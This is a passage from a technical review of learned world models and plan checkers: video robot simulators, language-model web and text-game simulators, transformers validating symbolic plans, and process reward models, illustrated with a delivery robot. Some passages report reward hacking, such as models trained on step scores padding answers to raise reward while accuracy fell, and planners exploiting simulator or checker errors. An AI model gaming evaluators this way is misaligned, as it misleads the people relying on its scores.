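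The simulator did worse at comparing different tasks. The best policy closed the laptop in 70% of real runs but only 5% of simulated ones, while for stacking objects the figures were 65% and 55%. Anyone relying on the simulator would conclude that this policy is far better at stacking than at closing the laptop, but in real runs it was slightly worse. Across all 21 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between real and simulated success is about 0.83, rising to 0.94 without the laptop task. The arm went for the laptop lid almost as often in simulation as in reality, so the error seems to arise after the gripper touches the lid.

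Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). It adapted its video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted 8 seconds, or about 400 actions at 50 per second, more than the 300 actions in Guo and colleagues' 20-second runs. People again judged the videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were again too low.

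The researchers then changed the scenes by adding soft toys, laying a coloured cloth in the background, or asking the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the strongest policy, the correlation between simulated and real success across these changes was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. This measure takes the largest gap in real success between each condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages those gaps. The simulator therefore mainly confused conditions whose real success rates were close. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to tell apart.

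Neither study breaks its results down by length. Every Veo run lasted 8 seconds, and the paper doesn't give the length of the training clips, so we can't tell how far the runs went beyond them. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The researchers list generating consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem, and a 40-minute delivery is far longer.

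### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

The first WorldGym study comes closest to breaking down results by length, although it compared the video model with a software simulator, LIBERO, rather than a real robot. Quevedo and colleagues ran one policy on four groups of tasks, with 32 runs per group and hundreds of steps per run.

| Group of tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
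| LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |

For LIBERO-Long, the group of longer tasks, the predicted rate is a third of the true rate, the lowest ratio of the four groups. We would expect this if errors build up over time. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and most of these figures have standard errors of 10 points or more.

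Quevedo and colleagues also added random noise to the policy's actions to make them unlike the training data. With a little noise, the policy succeeded in 9% of runs in LIBERO, but the video model predicted 50%. At two higher noise levels, the true rates were 6% and 0%, and the predicted rates were 28% and 12%. The predictions rank the three noisy versions correctly, but they place the original policy, at an average of 42% over the four groups, below the slightly noisy version. The standard errors are large enough that this reversal could be due to chance, but the video model still missed a true difference of more than 50 points between those two versions.

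The simulator scored familiar behaviour too low and unfamiliar behaviour too high, which is dangerous for a planner that searches for the highest score.

The later paper, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated results with those from real robots. It reports that simulated and real success were highly correlated, and that the simulator correctly ranked policies of different sizes and stages of training. A third-party summary gives the correlation as 0.78. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* has since run the same kind of test inside five video models, using 17 tasks and three policies, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Each run lasted 40 frames, so the test can't show whether agreement with real results would hold in longer runs.

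The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on which policies researchers tested, because a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied what makes these simulators reliable, using seven video models, eight tasks and more than 324,000 simulated runs. It found that reliability depends on the training data, the model's memory, how the model represents actions, and the metric used to measure reliability.

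### Language models that predict the next page

An agent that uses websites often can't undo a purchase or a sent message, so trying every option and going back isn't practical. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents WebDreamer, a system that uses a language model to predict what would happen after each candidate action. The agent then uses these predictions to choose an action. It did better on three benchmarks than agents that act without looking ahead. It was also competitive with a search that tries actions on the real site, and was four to five times as efficient. These results measure the whole agent, which can do well even if its predictions are inaccurate several steps ahead.

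In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on how actions change the state of text games and concluded that it was an unreliable simulator. Researchers have since trained language models specifically for simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, extends the approach to command-line output and app screen layouts.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such training helps on single steps and on whole runs. They recorded GPT-4o's runs in four multi-step environments: 40,000 each in ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures), and 70,000 in WebShop (online shopping). They trained two small language models on these runs to predict the environment's next response.

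Per-step accuracy was the share of next responses the model predicted exactly when given a true history. In ALFWorld, the best general-purpose model without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 77% of responses after seeing three examples. A model with only 7 billion parameters matched 99.9% after extra training.

For whole runs, an agent acted entirely inside the simulator, and the same actions were then repeated in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for one of the two trained models, Qwen2.5-7B.

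| Environment | Exact match per step | Consistency ratio | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 | 62% | 58% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 | 45% | 42% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 | 99% | 100% |
| WebShop | 79% | 0.67 | 30% | 22% |

Accuracy per step is a poor guide to these ratios. If mistakes were independent, only 3% of 10-step runs in TextWorld would match the real responses throughout, and about 10% in WebShop. Yet most plans from the TextWorld simulator still work, because many mismatches there are only different wordings of the same fact. Conversely, if a predicted page differs from the real one by a single digit in the price, the agent may buy the wrong item. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes the more general point that a high text-similarity score doesn't guarantee that the agent would make the same decision.

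The high figures for ALFWorld and SciWorld are also partly due to Li and colleagues giving the simulator a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. A simulator of a real website would have no such description. Their main results also combine runs of different lengths, so a ratio of 0.91 could hide a decline in the longest runs.

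### Starting again from real observations

WebShop has the lowest consistency ratio mainly because of its search results. A language model can't predict from a query exactly which products a shop has in stock, even if it has learned what a results page looks like. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Replanning needs an observation after every action, but here a single observation at the most unpredictable point removed most of the drift. The observation was also safe, because searching a shop doesn't commit the agent to anything. The delivery robot's engineers could do something similar by getting the current waiting time from the lift's control system before they simulate a route. This works only for facts that someone can look up in advance, so it can't show whether a door will be blocked in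 half an hour.

Li and colleagues also used the simulator to check purchases before the agent made them, because checking out ends the task. The agent went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. The simulator predicted just one step from a real history each time, so errors could not build up over simulated steps. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, though most agents gained only a few percentage points.

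More checks didn't always help. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was only 26%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks shift the agent's behaviour away from what the simulator has learned. Selection could also contribute. If the simulator wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 50 bad purchases is almost certain to get one approved.

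The choice of training runs also matters. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The wider mix raised the consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that neither simulator had seen, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was in the mix. It also raised the average simulated success of the four unseen agents from 26% to 43%, turning an underestimate of the true 37% into an overestimate.

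### The order of plans after drift

Video and text simulators can both rank policies roughly correctly even when their predictions have drifted. Guo and colleagues' video model missed about 40% of the real successes but did not reverse the order of any two policies on the same task. Li and colleagues' figures for seven agents allow the same check for text simulators, with 21 pairs of agents in each environment.

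| Environment | Pairs in the right order, Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs in the right order, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 | 19 |
| SciWorld | 16 | 20 |
| WebShop | 19 | 18 |

WebShop has by far the most drift, but the simulators rank the agents about as well there as elsewhere. The two simulators disagree most on SciWorld, where both are over 98% accurate per step, so with only seven agents, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The table omits TextWorld because nearly every agent succeeds there nearly every time.

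These comparisons average each policy or agent over many runs, so many of the errors cancel out. Someone choosing between two plans for a single delivery doesn't get that benefit, and the simulator may drift more on one plan than the other.

The most direct evidence on individual plans comes from replayed runs in TextWorld. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all of its runs inside the Qwen2.5-7B simulator, but when Li and colleagues replayed its actions in the real game, 31% of the runs failed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% failed. The simulator had marked all of these plans as successes, so its scores could not separate the plans that work from those that don't. Its estimate of GPT-4o-mini's success rate as an agent was still nearly right, at 100% against a true 97%, because an agent in the real game, unlike a fixed plan, can respond to what it finds there. Every replayed plan from GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and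 Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked, so the failures depend heavily on which agent wrote the plan.

The video studies have no equivalent figure. Guo and colleagues and Google DeepMind ran each policy separately in the simulator and on the robot, starting from the same scene, and the policy could choose different actions in each. Their results support using a video simulator to choose between policies for short tasks. To test whether it can also choose between two fixed plans, they would have to repeat the simulated actions on the robot, as Li and colleagues did in the text games.

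## Transformers that check symbolic plans

In the text games, Li and colleagues had to replay each plan in the real game to find out whether it would work. When someone has written down all the rules of an environment, an exact validator can check the plan instead, so researchers can test precisely whether an evaluator trained on short plans can judge long ones.

### Preconditions, effects and goals

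A symbolic plan is a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Suppose the engineers write these rules for part of the delivery robot's job.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Robot at reception, key at reception | Robot has key | Key at reception |
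| Go to the mailroom | Robot at reception, robot has key | Robot in mailroom | Robot at reception |
| Pick up the parcel | Robot in mailroom, parcel in mailroom | Robot has parcel | Parcel in mailroom |

The robot and the key start at reception, the parcel starts in the mailroom, and the goal is for the robot to have the parcel. The plan "take the key, go to the mailroom, pick up the parcel" is valid. If the first action is removed, the plan fails at the mailroom door. If only the last action is removed, the robot can carry out every remaining step but doesn't reach the goal.

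*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes an exact validator that makes three checks. Every line of the plan must be a properly formed action, each action's preconditions must hold in the state left by the earlier actions, and the goal must hold at the end. The validator updates its list of true facts after every action, so it checks action 200 the same way as action 2.

Planning researchers often check plans with VAL, an exact validator that reads rules written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and reports why a plan fails. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used these reports to train a language model to write plans. The model received 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that ran but missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible action.

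Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers to check plans without writing down the state after each action. The models therefore have to infer from the list of actions alone which facts are true at each point.

### Counting additions and removals

Sarrof and colleagues use a domain called Colors to explain why checking a plan can be hard for a transformer. One action puts a ball of some colour into a bag, and another removes all balls of that colour. To check a plan, the transformer might need to know whether the bag contains a red ball after the last action.

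Suppose the rules forbid adding red when the bag already contains it, and removing red when it doesn't. Additions and removals of red must then alternate, so if the bag starts empty, additions minus removals equals 1 when the bag contains red and 0 when it doesn't. For example, "add, remove, add" gives 2 − 1 = 1.

Transformers are well suited to this calculation. Their attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and when the weights are equal, this average gives the shares of actions that were additions and removals. The method is the same for longer plans, but the comparison has to be more precise, because one extra addition is 5% of a 20-action plan and only 0.5% of a 200-action plan.

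The count fails if the rules allow redundant actions. The sequence "add, add, remove" gives 2 − 1 = 1, although the bag is empty. The right answer depends only on the last action that involved red, so the transformer has to find that action.

Other domains require a parity calculation. In Lights Out, a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Whether a light is on at the end depends on whether the total number of presses on it and its neighbours is odd or even. The light's state after 57 such presses is the opposite of its state after 58, even though the share of these presses in the plan has hardly changed.

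Sarrof and colleagues distinguish four classes of domain.

| Class | What its actions can do | What a checker may have to work out | Predicted accuracy on longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | Whether any action has added the fact | Stays high |
| Well-formed | Always change every fact listed in their effects | Additions minus removals | Stays high |
| General STRIPS | Have fixed effects, which may be redundant | The last action that affected the fact | Falls in some domains |
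| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current state | Whether a count is odd or even | Falls in some domains |

STRIPS is the standard way of describing planning problems. Many STRIPS domains are well-formed, even when this isn't obvious from the rules. In Ferry, the rule for boarding a car doesn't require the car to be off the ferry, but a car waiting at a port can't also be on the ferry, so boarding always changes something. Satellite isn't well-formed. The only effect of taking a photograph is that the photograph exists, so taking it again changes nothing.

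Sarrof and colleagues checked ten domains from a 2023 planning competition by hand and found that the problem generators for seven of them produce only well-formed problems. The delivery robot's rules would not be well-formed if the robot could call a lift that was already on its way.

### What the theory guarantees

These predictions rely on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count earlier positions in a sequence and compare the counts. Earlier work proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs when no such program exists.

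For well-formed domains, Sarrof and colleagues prove that a program exists by showing how to write it. For each fact, the program starts with 1 if the fact is initially true and 0 if it isn't. It then adds the number of actions that make the fact true, subtracts the number that make it false, and uses these totals to check every precondition and the goal. In delete-free domains, the program only needs to check that the total is above zero.

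For the other two classes, they construct domains in which checking a plan amounts to solving a problem that has no C-RASP program. This doesn't make every domain in these classes hard, since every well-formed domain is also a STRIPS domain, for example. Engineers would have to look at their own domain's rules before applying the result.

C-RASP assumes a fixed list of symbols, but a second building has desks whose names never appeared in training. Sarrof and colleagues therefore added an operation that tests whether any two names match. A program can then confirm that the parcel the robot picks up in action 30 is the one it put down in action 12, even if no training plan included that parcel. They reach the same conclusions with this extended language, C\*-RASP, for plans that have both more actions and more objects.

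The guarantee assumes a form of learning that is much better behaved than real training:

- The learner finds the simplest transformer that gives the right answer on every possible input up to the training length. Real training uses a sample of inputs and may produce a more complicated solution.
- The learner considers only transformers that respond to the distance between two positions, not to the positions themselves, and that treat the numbers in object names in the same way. Engineers can encourage this in practice by shifting positions and object numbers by random amounts during training.
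- The transformers use idealised mathematical functions that real networks can only approximate.

Even under these assumptions, the guarantee holds only when the training length exceeds a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify, and it covers inputs up to twice the training length. It applies to transformers that give a verdict without writing out intermediate steps. It doesn't yet cover rotary position encodings, which many language models use to track word order.

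### Trained on 100 actions, tested on 200

Sarrof and colleagues tested their predictions on three domains, using a well-formed version and a second version of each. The second version had redundant actions in Colors, no delete effects in Heavy Grippers (in which a robot carries balls between rooms), and conditional effects in Lights Out.

The transformers for each version had the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on between 180,000 and 1.72 million plans of 11 to 100 actions. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Most of the invalid plans came from changing a single action in a valid plan, which makes the fault hard to spot. Some Heavy Grippers plans required changes to several actions, because sending one ball to the wrong room also meant changing the robot's route.

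The transformers were almost perfect on plans within the training length in five of the six versions. In the sixth, Lights Out with conditional effects, they did no better than guessing even at these lengths. This failure is consistent with the theory, but it is little evidence about longer plans because the transformers never learned to check short ones in this version.

In the well-formed version of Lights Out, by contrast, the transformers were perfect on plans of up to 200 actions. But this result may also be weak evidence about length, because the name of each action reveals the state of the lights it would affect. To make this version well-formed, Sarrof and colleagues replaced the single "press" action with 512 actions, one for each light and each combination of lit and unlit lights that the press would affect.

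In a valid plan, the last press turns off all the remaining lights, so the action's name always indicates that every light it affects is on. Sarrof and colleagues made the invalid plans by replacing this last press with a press on a different light. At that point, the only lit lights are those the original press would turn off, and every other press affects at least one unlit light. A transformer could therefore classify every plan correctly by reading only its last action. The transformers may not have used this shortcut, but their perfect scores don't rule it out.

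The other two domains, Colors and Heavy Grippers, are more informative. The table below shows results from the tests in which Sarrof and colleagues varied the numbers of objects and actions separately. "Other version" means the version with redundant actions for Colors and the delete-free version for Heavy Grippers.

| Domain | Objects | Actions | Accuracy, well-formed version | Accuracy, other version |
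|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 13 | 100 | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| Colors | 15 | 100 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| Colors | 15 | 141–160 | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| Colors | 15 | 181–200 | 99.3% | 63.5% |
| Heavy Grippers | 81–100 | 100 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Heavy Grippers | 121–140 | 100 | 100% | 96.2% |
| Heavy Grippers | 140 | 140–159 | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy Grippers | 140 | 160–179 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Heavy Grippers | 140 | 180–199 | 98.1% | 90.1% |

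The results for Colors match the theory. Accuracy stayed above 99% on the well-formed version but fell most of the way to chance on the version with redundant actions. Much of that fall seems to come from the extra objects. The longest training plans had about 10 objects, and at 100 actions, going from 13 objects to 15 reduced accuracy by 14 points. With 15 objects, making the plans nearly twice as long reduced it by only another 3 points, although accuracy was already closer to chance by then.

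In Heavy Grippers, accuracy on delete-free plans fell to 90% at 180 to 199 actions, even though the theory puts this version in the favourable group. With 140 objects, accuracy was still perfect at 140 to 159 actions, so engineers who stopped testing there would have had no warning of the drop.

### Choosing a version on long plans

Sarrof and colleagues evaluated each transformer 50 times during training and kept the version with the best validation performance. They had one validation set with plans of up to 100 actions and another with plans of 101 to 200, but they don't say in the paper which set they used to choose the version.

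If the long plans determined which versions were chosen, then 200-action plans were already within the validation horizon before the final test. That test used new plans, so its accuracies still fairly measure the chosen versions. But the delivery robot's engineers know outcomes only for short plans, so they might not be able to find the same versions. For example, Gros and colleagues used a fixed validation set of small problems and missed a much better Blocksworld version from the same training run.

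Sarrof and colleagues also excluded one of their four training runs on Colors with redundant actions, because it didn't become accurate even on short plans. The accuracies for that version therefore describe only runs that succeeded within the training length. The experiments provide no evidence about plans of 300 actions, whichever set they used for selection.

### Finding the last relevant action

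*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) proves that a transformer can check action sequences perfectly in any STRIPS domain with a fixed set of objects, including domains with redundant actions. This result at first seems to contradict the theory.

Their proof uses a different kind of attention. When ordinary attention finds three equally relevant earlier actions, it gives each a third of the weight. Stick-breaking attention works backwards from the current action, and each relevant action takes a share of the weight that remains. If sⱼ is the relevance of action j on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight when checking action i is

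sⱼ × (1 − sⱼ₊₁) × (1 − sⱼ₊₂) × … × (1 − sᵢ₋₁)

If all three actions in "add, add, remove" have a relevance of 0.9, the removal gets a weight of 0.9, the second addition 0.09 and the first 0.009. The removal would still get 0.9 if 200 additions came before it. The transformer can therefore find the last action that affected the bag, which it couldn't do by counting.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues built a network called the STRIPS Transformer, which has a separate attention unit for each fact. Each unit's weights record which actions require the fact, which change it and which make it false. With the right weights, the network's output matches an exact validator's on action sequences of any length.

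Training doesn't always find the right weights. In the larger of two maze domains, when every sequence could begin in a different state, the STRIPS Transformer correctly classified only 16% of its training sequences and 2% of the longer test sequences. A more conventional transformer, with stick-breaking attention but without a separate unit for each fact, correctly classified all of the training sequences and 96% of the test sequences.

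Training may therefore fail to produce a perfect checker even when the network can represent one. Training on short plans makes a perfect checker harder to find, because many sets of weights give right answers on short plans and wrong ones on long plans, yet fit the training data as well as a perfect checker would. C-RASP is an attempt to predict which solution training will find, whereas the proof for the STRIPS Transformer shows only that a good solution exists.

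Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 50 actions and tested on sequences of up to 200, except in the maze, where the limits were 200 and 400. They chose among versions by accuracy on the training data alone, so the long sequences did not influence the choice. They scored the transformer as correct on a sequence only if it was right about every action. The table compares stick-breaking attention with ordinary attention, using two ways of encoding an action's position.

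| Domain | Test sequences within training length | Ordinary attention, sinusoidal positions | Ordinary attention, rotary positions | Stick-breaking attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | about 25% | 23.7% | 36.3% | 99.8% |
| Ferry | about 25% | 25.8% | 53.0% | 99.9% |
| N-puzzle | about 25% | 25.3% | 40.2% | 99.7% |
| Logistics | about 25% | 28.1% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Maze | about 50% | 51.0% | 57.8% | 95.8% |

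The first column of percentages follows from how Núñez-Molina and colleagues generated the tests. They spread the test lengths evenly between zero and the maximum, so about a quarter of the test sequences (half in the maze) were no longer than the training sequences. The transformers with sinusoidal positions scored close to these shares in every domain. The simplest explanation is that they were right about nearly every sequence within the training length and wrong about nearly every longer one.

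The other scores also overstate accuracy on long sequences because they are averaged over all lengths. If stick-breaking attention was perfect within the training length, its 95.8% average in the maze means it was correct on about 92% of the longer sequences.

The poor results for Ferry are surprising, because Sarrof and colleagues classify Ferry as well-formed and the theory predicts that ordinary attention can handle it. But Núñez-Molina and colleagues' test was harder. Its longest sequences were four times the training length rather than twice. About half of the actions in the training sequences were impossible and changed nothing, so the longest training sequences had only about 25 effective actions, compared with up to 200 in the test.

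The scoring was also stricter. If a sequence required 200 judgements and mistakes were independent, a transformer that got 99.3% of judgements right would get only about 25% of sequences completely right. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but anyone relying on the theory could easily be working outside the conditions under which Sarrof and colleagues tested it.

### Language models prompted to check plans

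A general-purpose language model can also check plans without special training. Researchers describe the rules, the starting state, the goal and the plan in words, ask whether the plan is valid, and compare the answer with VAL's. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) both tested GPT-4 this way.

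| Test | Valid plans accepted (sensitivity) | Invalid plans rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2023 | 54 of 55 (98%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| Blocksworld, 2024 | 131 of 155 (85%) | 281 of 345 (81%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld, 2024 | 3 of 103 (3%) | 395 of 397 (99.5%) |

The low specificity in the 2023 test is partly due to the test's design. GPT-4 kept writing new plans for each problem until it accepted one or reached 15 rounds, and the table counts only its verdict on the last plan. If it rejected four invalid plans and then accepted a fifth invalid one, the table recorded one mistake and none of the correct rejections. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of GPT-4's specificity on a single plan, but it does show that a system that keeps trying until an unreliable checker approves can end up with an invalid plan.

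Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the meaningful names with unrelated words. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of these plans correctly, barely more than the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan. An exact validator would give the same verdicts under either set of names. For Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 71.8%, but the counts in the table imply 82%, so that result is less certain.

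Stechly and colleagues also measured how the choice of checker affects a system's success at finding plans. GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 Blocksworld problems in one attempt. When it checked its own plans and tried again after each rejection, it solved 55%. When VAL checked the plans and reported the first error, GPT-4 solved 87%. In Mystery Blocksworld, checking its own plans reduced GPT-4's success rate from 4% to zero, while VAL's reports raised it to 8%.

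Much of VAL's benefit came from having a checker that doesn't make mistakes. When GPT-4 answered each Blocksworld question 15 times without feedback, and VAL picked out a valid plan if there was one, the success rate was 68%. With 25 answers it was 72%. More attempts can't lower the success rate when the checker never accepts an invalid plan. The earlier *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also found VAL's feedback useful. With it, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had previously failed.

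Unlike GPT-4, newer reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. In *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions, GPT-4o scored 52.5% on checking whole plans, its lowest score on any multiple-choice task. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored at least 63.1% on every task.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent open models with up to 27 billion parameters on a harder version of the same benchmark. Its statistical analysis suggests that the models' scores depend on two separate abilities. The first, needed to judge whether an action is possible, what state it leads to and whether a plan is valid, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, needed to judge which states are reachable at all, hardly improved.

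The same study found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activations could often judge whether candidate answers were valid more accurately than the model itself. The classifier's accuracy was 66% on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the relevant information.

These scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't show the plan length at which a model stops being reliable. Sarrof and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers got much worse at writing plans as the plans became longer, but only a few that examined how well transformers check plans.

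Reasoning models may cope better with long plans because they can write out the full state after each action and check the next action against it. Redundant actions then cause no difficulty. But an error in one written state can carry over to the next, as in a rollout. If a model updates the state correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all the states right in 95% of 50-action plans and 82% of 200-action plans.

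### When the written rules are wrong

An exact validator makes no such errors, but it checks plans only against the written rules. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold when the specification is correct, and that language models often write specifications that look plausible but that a planner can't use. Suppose the engineers' rules for the delivery robot don't include the courtyard gate closing at six. VAL will approve a plan that crosses the courtyard at seven, whether the plan has 5 actions or 500.

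Errors in the rules can also matter more in longer plans. If 1% of the actions the rules allow fail in the real building, and the failures are independent, a 50-action plan will work only 61% of the time, even though VAL has correctly found that it follows the rules.

Another weak point is the translation of a language model's output into the validator's input. *LexiCon* (2025) replaces any incorrectly formatted action with the valid action whose spelling is closest. This can correct a small typing error, but it can also change the plan. If a model writes "desk 2114" in a building with desks 214 and 211, the validator may approve a delivery to the wrong desk. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* counts any malformed action as a failure, which avoids this problem but rejects some plans that a person would understand.

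Exact validators need no training in a new domain, as long as someone supplies the rules. The model that Belcamino and colleagues trained on ten domains wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains but for none from two other domains. Rewards from VAL didn't change this. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) also uses VAL's feedback to train a language model, and leaves for future work the task of teaching models to check their own plans.

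If nobody has written down the rules, it may be possible to extract them from a learned checker. Núñez-Molina and colleagues did this by running their trained transformers on short sequences and testing, after every action, which facts the transformers treated as true. This gave them an estimated state before and after each action. They listed a fact as a precondition of an action if it held before at least 95% of that action's occurrences, and worked out the action's effects from the most common change. A standard planner then used these rules to solve new problems.

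The results were good even for the transformers with ordinary attention, which had failed on long sequences. The planner solved every problem in four domains and 98% in the maze when it used rules extracted from short sequences, but 0% to 32% with rules extracted from long ones, depending on the domain and the position encoding. It was therefore better to use the transformer only within its training length and leave longer plans to a program that applies the extracted rules.

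This method needed 100,000 training sequences per domain, a complete list of the relevant facts, and actions that always have the same effects. The delivery robot's engineers might be able to use it to learn which doors need which keys, but not how long the robot will wait for the lift.

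## Finding the first wrong step in a long record

When a symbolic plan breaks a rule, VAL reports the first action that breaks it. Suppose the delivery robot finishes a 50-action run with the parcel on the wrong desk, and the engineers want to find the first mistake. No written rules cover a misread label or a misunderstood request, so they need a learned evaluator that checks the record step by step. Researchers have developed such evaluators mainly to check language models' written reasoning, and more recently records of agents using tools. In this work, a step is usually a passage of reasoning or one agent message, which may contain several actions or none.

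### Scoring a prefix

A process reward model is a language model trained to score every step of a record. To score step 10, it reads the task and the first 10 steps, together called a prefix, and estimates how likely those steps are to contain no mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a blank line follows every step and a small added network turns the model's internal state at each blank line into a score. The model reads from left to right, so the score for step 10 can't depend on step 11.

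The most direct way to get training labels is to have people mark the first wrong step, but this is expensive. A common substitute is to have a language model finish the task several times from each prefix and use the share of correct endings as the label. Jia and colleagues object that this label depends on what happens after the step as well as on the step itself.

This problem should get worse in long tasks. If the language model gets each remaining step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, then after a correct fifth step it will complete a 10-step task in 77% of attempts, but a 100-step task in only 0.8%. Even with eight attempts at the long task, there is only a 6% chance that any succeeds, so a good fifth step would usually get the worst possible label.

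Step-level critics need no such training. They are general-purpose language models that read the whole record and list the steps they judge wrong. They can use later steps as evidence, such as a receptionist's complaint at action 45 that reveals a mistake at action 12, but they have to search a much longer text for each mistake.

### Combining step scores

To accept or reject a record, or to choose between two, the engineers must combine the step scores into one. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.90 for a 10-step record and 0.37 for a 100-step record, while the minimum is 0.99 for both. When scores are noisy, the minimum also tends to fall with length, because the lowest of 100 scores is usually lower than the lowest of 10. A third rule rejects the record at the first step whose score falls below a threshold and reports that step as the error.

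The product has a clear meaning if each score is the probability that a step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a model on this basis. If h(k) is the probability that step k is the first wrong one, given that no earlier step was wrong, the probability that the record is still correct after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

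For records with a right final answer, training raises S at the last step. For the others, it lowers S and raises the probability that the first mistake came at the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues used S to choose among 128 answers to each of 500 maths problems. With one small model, this gave a right answer for 56.6% of the problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model. Training without the first-mistake labels reduced the 56.6% figure to 38.2%. The comparisons vary the number of candidate answers, not their length.

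Some ways of combining scores favour longer attempts just because they are longer. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps in eight attempts at each of a set of research tasks, then chose one attempt per task. Choosing the attempt with the most good steps, which favours long attempts, did 4 to 8 percentage points worse than choosing the one with the highest share of good steps. This held for all five models that supplied the labels. But using the share favours agents that give up early, because they have little time to make mistakes. Fan and colleagues saw this in their weakest agent, which completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps.

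Zhang and colleagues trained a language model using step scores as rewards. When the scores came from two existing types of process reward model, the language model learned to write long, repetitive answers, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Their own method gives each step a reward of log(1 − h), which is never above zero, so padding an answer can't raise its total reward.

### How false flags add up

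Suppose again that a checker wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently, and that the engineers reject any record with a flag. A correct 10-step record passes 90% of the time, but a correct 100-step record passes only 37% of the time.

The engineers could require stronger suspicion before the checker flags a step, but it would then miss more real mistakes. Suppose the checker gives each step a suspicion score, and the scores of correct and wrong steps follow normal distributions with the same spread and means three standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens if the engineers adjust the threshold so that 90% of correct records pass.

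| Steps in the record | Correct records that pass with 1% false flags | False-flag rate at which 90% pass | Wrong steps caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.05% | 76% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.105% | 47% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.0105% | 24% |

A threshold that works well on 10-step records is therefore wrong for 100-step ones, and engineers can't adjust it without knowing how the scores of correct and wrong steps are distributed in long records.

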